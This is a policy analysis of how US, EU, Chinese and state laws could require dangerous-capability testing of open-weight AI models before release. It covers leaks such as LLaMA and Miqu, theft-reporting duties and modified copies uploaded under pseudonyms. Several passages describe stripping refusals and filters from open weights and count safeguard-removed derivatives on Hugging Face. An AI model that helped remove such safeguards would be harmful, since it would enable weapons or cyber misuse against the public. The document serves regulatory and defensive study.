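The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

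The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by 30 days. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without them. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, which could matter a great deal for open models.

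If the bill covered foreign developers, Moonshot would have had to approach the NSA at least a month before launching K3. The concern that Ropes & Gray raised about the voluntary programme would be much more serious under the bill. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would get full access, which a Chinese laboratory might refuse or Beijing might forbid. The laboratory could publish the weights from China instead, and Americans could still download them unless the government also had power over the hubs.

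Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for government review of American companies' models, since those companies can work with the NSA. Chinese developers might be more willing to accept a private evaluator, particularly one outside the United States, but its results would be less useful if it could not run classified tests.

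In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026) writes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and could challenge a block in federal court. Negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and had published no text by 14 September.

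The Senate bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If senators define "most advanced" as the current frontier, the bill would not cover most open models, because they trail the frontier by several months, and they would later reach the same capabilities without a review. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of dangerous capability would avoid this problem.

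Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators check them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary issue an order without first going to a judge.

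The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would be difficult for any open-weight developer to comply with. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Developers can't do that once the weights are on other people's computers. If the bill applied to open models, it could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable ones.

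### Comparison and status in December 2026

The table compares how the measures apply to a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. "Unsettled" means the answer depends on wording that lawmakers have not published or on rules that agencies have not yet written.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Foreign developers covered? | Publishing weights covered? | Pressure on a firm with no US presence |
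|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | In effect | Nothing; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Free to take part | Reportedly left out | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure; developer must follow its own testing plan | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Weak; fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Yes, if the model is used in New York | Yes | Weak; fines up to $3 million |
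| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Disclosure and third-party audit | Probably | Probably | Weak; an audit needs cooperation |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | NSA review before release | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; under revision | Disclosure, with audits for larger developers; emergency orders | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Some; orders also bind those who help the developer |
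| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Duty of care; government can block a release | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers by October | Testing and independent evaluation; a court can halt a model | Unsettled | Unsettled | Weak once the weights are public |

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these proposals in its current term. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

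Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, which may help the stricter proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The revised version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models.

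None of the reported changes would lower the compute threshold or require a foreign developer to appoint an American representative. Gottheimer's separate bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It could take effect without Moonshot's cooperation because it restricts what federal agencies may use.

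## Leaving the testing to the developer's own government

The EU and the US would struggle to make Moonshot test a model, but the Chinese government could order it to. China already requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the Chinese public, although those tests mostly check for forbidden content rather than help with weapons or cyberattacks. In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the country's most advanced models. Other governments could rely on Chinese testing only if it covered the dangers they worry about and they could check the results.

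### What China already tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment of any public service that could influence opinion. The company offering the service must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit its own assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials then try out the model themselves.

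China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in a 2024 standard, which lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as undermining state power, discrimination and breach of copyright. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The committee also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

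A model can pass such a test and still be dangerous. A refusal to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious counts as an acceptable answer, even if the model could explain it. Passing is therefore some reassurance about a chatbot on the company's own servers, but much less about published weights, because users can remove the refusals.

Publishing weights probably does not trigger the Chinese rules. They apply only to companies that provide AI services within China, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, and the Interim Measures exempt developers that offer no service to the Chinese public. Moonshot runs its Kimi chatbot in China, so it has to register that service. A laboratory that only uploaded weights would probably have nothing to register, and whoever built a public chatbot from them would have to register it instead.

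Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) cites the Chinese screening to argue that Beijing could hardly object if Washington made market access conditional on safety tests. That is a reasonable argument that the condition would be fair, but CAISI would learn very little about biological or cyber risks from a certificate issued by the Chinese regulator.

### From the talks of mid-2026 to the October draft

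Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that Beijing already had the legal power to limit open releases, so its restraint suggests that officials did not consider the security risks serious enough to use it.

That may be changing. In mid-2026 China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released.

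An expert panel had already outlined a three-tier system in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them. More advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would either withhold the most sensitive models or limit them to domestic use. Limiting a model to domestic use is hardly compatible with open weights, because anyone in China who downloaded it could send it abroad.

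On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of certain large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

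- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The compute threshold is the same as California's, and no Chinese model is known to have reached it. The largest training runs for Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The parameter threshold matters more in practice, because four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had exceeded it by 20 October. A developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters, but the ranking condition might still apply.

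Reports differ on how widely the draft would apply. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. If that is right, a developer could argue that its model falls outside the controls because its training data came from the public internet.

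The draft would restrict open models much less than the thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not cover K3's weights. Foreigners could also keep using covered models through apps and online services. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that, for exports involving open-source development, the ministry promises measures such as automatic licences, which would let a company go ahead once it had registered. Many open releases might therefore get the treatment that the May panel had wanted only for basic tools.

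A temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day the draft appeared. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include publishing weights. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is also above 2 trillion parameters, by 5 November, so the duty evidently did not keep them private. If Moonshot published them after 16 October and publication counts as an export, it had to register first.

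The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The temporary duty lasts until the final list takes effect.

The licence matters more to a testing mandate than the thresholds do, because it would give China a known developer, a deadline before publication and an authority that can punish the developer for missing it. Officials would still have to add a test, since the thresholds measure a model's size and rank, which are weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Officials would also have to stop granting licences automatically to open models.

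It is uncertain whether Chinese officials want to use the controls to block dangerous models. The Commerce Ministry says the controls are about safety, and it specifically mentions AI that can write and modify malicious code on its own. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. An official with that priority might block a harmless model because it contains valuable techniques and approve a dangerous one because its design is already well known.

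### How mutual recognition would work

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test instead of repeating it. The EU and the United States already do this for many inspections of medicine factories. To do the same for AI models, two governments would have to agree on common tests, share the results and be able to check them.

Common tests need shared methods as well as shared questions, because scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try, for example on whether they give the model software tools and several attempts. Testers should also remove an open-weight model's refusals before testing it. If American testers did this and Chinese testers didn't, the same model could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

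Exchanging results is difficult because a detailed report on a biological-weapons test could help someone make a weapon. The governments could share scores and a description of the method while keeping the most sensitive questions secret. The US has an extra problem with cyber tests, because the June executive order makes the government's own tests classified.

Open weights make the results easier to check. Suppose a Chinese government laboratory had tested K3 before Moonshot published it on 27 July. The laboratory could have sent CAISI the scores and a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Once the weights were public, CAISI could have downloaded them, confirmed that the hash matched and repeated part of the test with new questions. If its scores were very different from the laboratory's, CAISI could have stopped accepting that laboratory's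 results.

This check would have come too late to keep K3 private, but a laboratory that expects others to repeat its tests has a good reason to report its results honestly. The hash would cover only one version of the weights, so the governments would need a separate rule for conversions such as NVIDIA's 4-bit copy.

The arrangement would be lopsided, because China could not check the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way. It would have to trust American scores or ask for access. Washington is unlikely to grant access to the most capable cyber models, since it barred foreigners from Anthropic's in June. The United States also has little to offer in exchange on open models, because its voluntary framework reportedly leaves them out.

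Just Security suggests having a neutral international agency test the models and produce assessments that every government would accept. Governments would then not be assessing their own companies' models, but both countries would have to hand unreleased models to outsiders, which is a bigger concession than exchanging scores.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

As of late November 2026, the dialogue had produced a channel for reporting incidents and some talk of comparing test methods, but no announced agreement to share tests or accept each other's results.

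The US and Chinese presidents agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start an official dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was partly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade talks in September.

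At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up the channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end. The channel could help after an attack, but it does not require anyone to test a model before release.

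Bessent came closest to the subject of testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices would be a sensible first step towards common tests, but each government could still ignore what it learned.

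The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

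The most specific result, according to Bessent, was the presidents' agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements released after the talks did not include this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Mutual recognition of tests would need a written, checkable commitment, which this understanding lacks.

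### Rivalry and common threats

Washington and Beijing could recognise each other's tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and leave out content. Sceptics of leaving tests to Beijing can point out that Chinese regulators treat as harmful some political speech that American law protects, which is a good reason not to recognise each other's tests in full. But the two governments' stated concerns about the other risks overlap a lot. China's Commerce Ministry justified the October draft partly by the danger of non-state actors acquiring the technology. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible topics for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

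A more serious problem is that each government benefits from its own companies' releases. Open weights have brought Chinese developers users and influence around the world, and Beijing would give some of that up by delaying a release. The harm from a dangerous model may fall mostly on other countries. Beijing therefore has a reason to test leniently, as does Washington if an American company publishes a powerful model.

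Rivalry also affects which results a government would share. Intelligence agencies can use a model that is good at finding software flaws, so the developer's own government has some reason to welcome a high score on a cyber test. The Decoder reports that Chinese officials fear Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos against them, and that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, wants China to build its own equivalent. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither attitude makes the two countries likely to share their full cyber results with each other soon.

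The usual reply is that both governments fear attacks by third parties, such as terrorists and criminals, who could download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks China will have to accept that some models will become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. If the Chinese government reaches that conclusion, it will have its own reasons to test models before publication, whatever the US government offers.

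This reply is strongest for biological weapons, because an engineered disease could spread to the country whose model helped create it, and a government gains little from letting strangers have that capability. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a government may hope that criminals will mostly attack its rivals. The two countries would therefore probably find it easiest to start with a shared biological test. The American programme would have to change first, since the tests under the June order cover only cyber skills.

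## When weights leak before anyone decides to release them

Most testing mandates tie their deadline to the developer's decision to release a model. A leak makes the weights public without that decision, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and with Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, in 2024. If an untested model leaked, its developer might not have broken any testing rule under current law in the EU, California or New York. California and New York would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

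### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would license the model for noncommercial research and approve applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. Approved applicants received copies of the weights, so Meta had to trust each of them not to pass the files on.

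On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to a torrent of Meta's large language model, which let users download the files from one another. The link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

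Meta began requesting copyright takedowns of the copies within days, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against a repository called llama-dl. The contractor alleged that most of the repository's forks, or copies made by other users, were also infringing, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub could not remove the torrent or the files on people's computers. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because a training process computes them and no person writes them.

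The takedowns mostly affected people who were willing to follow Meta's rules. Stanford researchers had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the time, pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

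In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks of that happening. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through its own servers instead.

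The senators had little evidence of serious harm by then. They mentioned Alpaca, which Stanford had taken offline after it gave false and troubling answers, and people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that LLaMA would write a scam message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* worried more about the letter's effect on open-source AI. Meta nonetheless soon released a successor, Llama 2, that anyone could download if they accepted its licence.

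LLaMA was small by today's standards. By the 6 × P × D formula, training its largest version took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eighteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. No current mandate would presumptively require a dangerous-capability test for it. The case is still useful because a far more capable model could leak in the same way.

### Miqu and two incidents at Anthropic

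Miqu appeared through a link on 4chan in early 2024. Some users suspected that Mistral had released it on purpose, because the company was known for publishing models with little announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

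The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early user tests. The watermark may have helped Mistral work out which customer's copy had leaked, but it did not stop anyone from running the model.

Better security at Mistral's offices would not have prevented this leak, and it probably would not have prevented the LLaMA leak either, since so many outsiders had legitimate copies. Each additional organisation that holds the weights has its own staff and security weaknesses.

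Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 were leaks of a different kind. In March, a default setting in the company's content management system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including details of an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that outsiders had gained access to the model, reportedly by guessing its location.

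The first incident exposed documents, and the second gave people access to a hosted model, which the company running it can cut off. Neither is the same as losing the weights. But the March mistake suggests how weights could leak without being stolen. A developer that stored weights in a folder with the same default setting would publish the model by accident.

### Does a leak count as a release?

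Whether a law's duties apply to leaked weights depends on what triggers those duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is placing a model on the market, which requires a "supply" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A developer whose weights were stolen has not supplied them to anyone, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Another term in the Act, "putting into service", includes a company's own use but applies only to AI systems, not to models.

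In *California SB 53* (2025), the trigger is to "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition. A court might decide that a developer who left weights in a public folder had made them available, even by mistake. It would be much harder to say this of a developer whose servers were hacked.

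New York's original definition of deployment was broader. Under State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a developer deployed a model if it used the model or made it "foreseeably available" to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation. The word "foreseeably" could have covered the LLaMA leak, if the model had been large enough, because the senators' main complaint was that Meta should have foreseen the leak. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that replaced this definition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it will never apply.

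Often the more important question is whether the developer had deployed the model before it leaked. Mistral's early-access customers wanted to use Miqu, so under the California definition Mistral deployed it when it delivered the files. A large developer would have had to provide a summary of its risk assessments by then. Meta could have argued that it had not deployed LLaMA, because both states exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and Meta told Vice that it shared its models with researchers "to help us evaluate and improve" them. A developer could therefore give weights to hundreds of outside researchers, any of whom could leak them, without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

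Europe has a narrower version of this exception. According to the preamble of the European Union's *AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But a company that supplies weights to outsiders in Europe as part of its business, even for free, has probably placed the model on the market, and Meta's programme would likely have counted as doing so.

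### Who would have broken a testing mandate

If someone steals a model's weights before the developer has tested it, the developer's report is not yet due in California or New York, because it has not deployed the model. A large developer might still have broken the law if it was already using the model extensively inside the company, because it must publish and follow a framework that covers reviewing risk assessments before such use. In the EU, the Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from the start of the main training run, but a company that has never placed a model on the market could argue that it is not yet a provider.

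A developer that tested its model for closed release has usually done everything the law requires, but its tests may not have measured the risk from leaked weights. Suppose the developer found that its model was safe to offer to customers because a filter on its servers blocked questions about pathogens. A thief gets the weights without the filter and can also train the model to stop refusing such questions. The developer's risk assessment was accurate for the product it sold, but a government can learn very little from it about the stolen copy.

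Someone who steals model weights has probably committed several crimes, such as computer intrusion and theft of trade secrets. Skipping a dangerous-capability test is not a crime for the thief, because SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model and the AI Act applies to whoever developed it or had it developed. A customer's employee who leaks weights, as in the Miqu case, may only have broken a contract.

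People who repost the files are even further from the mandate. The AI Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available, and weights on their own are a model, not a system. Reposters may infringe copyright if weights are protected, and Meta's notices relied on that claim. But a copyright notice has nothing to do with safety, and only the rights holder can send one, so a regulator could not send one if the developer chose not to.

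### Security and reporting duties

Developers have duties to protect weights. The AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty on providers of systemic-risk models, who should take accidental leaks and theft into account, according to recital 115. California and New York require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Illinois has enacted a similar rule that takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

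None of the three states sets a minimum level of security. A developer chooses its own measures and must then follow them. Developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework, even though their weights would be just as useful to a thief.

California and New York both count theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft before it has killed or injured anyone does not have to report it to either state. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies does not change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

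| Rule | Which leaks or thefts a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that lead to a serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights | Five days for the first report |
| California SB 53 | Theft or unauthorised access that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
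| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed (replaced) | Theft, escape or accidental release that showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the Illinois deadlines from the bill before it became law, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the same figures for the final version.

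New York's original rule was the most useful of the state laws for dealing with a leak. It explicitly covered accidental release and applied even if no one had been harmed yet. Fines for a first violation could reach $10 million, ten times the current maximum. New York now has a shorter reporting deadline than California, but that matters little if most thefts don't have to be reported. Its fines for failing to report also apply only to large developers.

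Early reports matter because the first days after a theft are the only time anyone can do much about it. Police might find the thief before the files spread, and hosts could be told what to look for. By the time someone has died, the weights may have been public for months.

### Testing before internal use

Lawmakers could require the test before a developer's staff start using a model for their own work, so that a model stolen later would at least have been tested. The developer would also learn how dangerous the model is in time to decide how carefully to guard it.

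California took a small step in this direction with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can comply without testing each model before its first use. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety procedures before training began, but the governor vetoed it. The law firm ZwillGen lists those procedures among the provisions SB 53 left out.

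An earlier deadline has three main weaknesses. Someone can steal an unfinished model during training, before any reasonable deadline. The developer may also make the model more capable after the test, and Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Finally, a regulator cannot see when internal use begins, as it can with a public launch, so it would depend on the company's internal records or on employees who speak up.

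Companies will also object to the delay, since their engineers want to use a new model as soon as it works. A short screening test before internal use, with full testing before release, would address much of that objection. In Europe, lawmakers would probably have to amend the AI Act to require this, because models still in research and development fall outside its definition.

### Testing every model as if its weights could become public

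A test done before a leak is of limited use if it measures the model only with its safeguards on. Under a stricter design, developers would test closed models as thoroughly as open ones. Testers would remove the model's refusals, switch off every filter and train it further on dangerous subjects, then measure what a capable thief could get out of it.

New York's original law came close to this. A developer had to explain in its protocol how it tested whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The current version requires large developers only to describe their own thresholds and assessments.

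The main advantage is that the results remain valid after a leak. A government that learned of a theft could look up what the stolen model can do instead of starting a new evaluation while the files spread. The results are also useful when developers change their release plans. Meta restricted LLaMA to researchers, then published its successor within months. A company that had already tested for the worst case could make that switch without new tests.

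One objection to testing a very large model by retraining it to be dangerous is the cost of skilled people and computing power. The retraining also creates a version of the model with no safeguards, which is an even more attractive target for theft than the original. Testers can only use the methods they know, and somebody may find a better way to bring out a dangerous ability two years after the weights have leaked.

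The most serious difficulty is deciding what should happen when a model fails. Many of the best closed models might fail such a test, although their developers can offer them fairly safely behind filters. Banning every model that failed would block useful products because of a theft that may never happen. It would make more sense to let the result determine how well the developer must protect the weights. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon once its filters were removed might have to keep all copies on its own servers, with no downloads for researchers or early-access customers. That restriction would have prevented the Miqu leak and very probably the LLaMA leak.

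### Strict liability and the incentive to stay silent

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm done with its leaked weights even if it had taken reasonable care. The argument for this is that the developer knows its own security far better than any regulator does and can decide which precautions are worth the money. Victims would also have somebody to sue even if the thief was anonymous or worked for a foreign government.

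No law discussed here goes that far. New York's original act held a developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if the harm was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it, for example with better security. That standard is closer to ordinary negligence, and victims could not have sued under the act.

Strict liability would also be hard to apply. A victim would have to prove that an attacker used the leaked model rather than one of many similar ones. An attack that does billions of dollars in damage could bankrupt a smaller developer before the developer had compensated every victim. If the rule covered only leaks, it would encourage developers to publish their weights, since doing so would remove the liability. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to make developers liable for deliberate releases too, a much larger change that the open-source community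 would fiercely oppose.

Liability gives developers a reason not to report stolen weights. Suppose a developer discovers a theft that nobody else knows about, and expects to owe $1 billion if someone later traces an attack to its weights. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If silence lowers the chance of having to pay the damages by more than 0.1 percentage points, the developer saves money by hiding the theft, even if it is certain to pay the fine. The fine applies only if the state requires a report, which at present it usually does not.

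A legislature could encourage developers to report thefts by capping damages for those that report within, say, 72 hours and removing the cap for those that conceal a theft. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, which spares developers some bad publicity. But victims might still obtain a confidential report and use it in a lawsuit, so developers would probably also want a guarantee that the report itself could not be used as evidence against them.

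## Pseudonymous uploaders and modified copies

When someone uploads a model under an invented name, a regulator may have nobody to fine, whereas a leaked model at least comes from an identifiable company. Most pseudonymous uploads are probably altered copies of models that other people trained, and the EU's guidelines make a modifier responsible for a new test only after a very large amount of extra training. Hubs can often work out which model a copy came from, so one thorough test of the original could cover most copies. Regulators could then limit identity checks to large models whose origin nobody can establish.

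### Publishing under an invented name

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face with an email address and a made-up username. The uploader creates a repository, adds the model files and usually writes a model card, which describes the model and its licence. Nobody at Hugging Face has to approve the model first, and strangers can download it within minutes.

The hub may know the uploader's email address and IP address, and a court could order it to hand them over. But a careful uploader can make sure that neither can be traced to them. In that case the government could not collect a fine or serve an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

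Even a regulator that found the uploader might have no case under the AI Act if the upload was not part of a commercial activity, and many uploaders sell nothing.

### Which uploads need a new test

| Upload | What differs from the tested model | New dangerous-capability test? |
|---|---|---|
| New model of unknown origin | Possibly everything | Yes, in full |
| Unaltered re-upload | Nothing | No |
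| Quantized copy | Numerical precision | No, after a quick check that nothing else changed |
| Derivative with safeguards removed | Willingness to answer, and sometimes knowledge | Only if the first test left the safeguards on, or the modifier added dangerous knowledge |

A powerful new model from an unknown developer should be rare. Training one the size of K3 costs tens of millions of dollars in computing power, and few people with that much money publish under a false name. An unfamiliar large model is more likely to be a leak, as Miqu was, or a disguised copy. It still needs a full test unless somebody shows where it came from.

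Derivatives without safeguards are much more common. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new abilities, so if Moonshot had tested K3 with its refusals removed, the result would also apply to every copy that others had modified in the same way. A version of K3 trained further on virology papers may have new abilities, so it would need its own test.

Developers rarely report testing of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open models from 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on what the model could do after being deliberately retrained to be harmful. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, but a regulator can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

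### How many modified models there are

The most detailed count of models without safeguards is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research firm 10a Labs. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for such models. They then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 repositories they found, and it rejected 30 percent as irrelevant.

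That left 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, mostly quantized copies that run on home computers. On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies. The remaining 725 repositories were merged models and datasets.

Mostly different people remove models' safeguards and repackage the modified copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that removed safeguards and at least 1,011 that repackaged the results, but only 24 percent of the accounts that removed safeguards also repackaged models. Most of the accounts that removed safeguards published a single model.

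Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of all redistributions. The largest account, which describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public, published 2,905 redistributions. The third published 364, among more than 26,000 models of all kinds. It says it belongs to the same team as the largest, so there may be fewer than three independent operators. The third account's owner is a student developer in Cyprus, according to the study, so some uploaders are quite easy to find.

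The second-largest account, with 936 redistributions, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the researchers collected their data. The study does not say who removed it or why. 10a Labs argues that its files still exist in other people's copies, but does not count them.

Repackaging is concentrated in a few large accounts, which makes them an obvious target for regulators. New accounts could probably replace them, though, because repackagers only convert models that others have already modified, and much of the work is automated.

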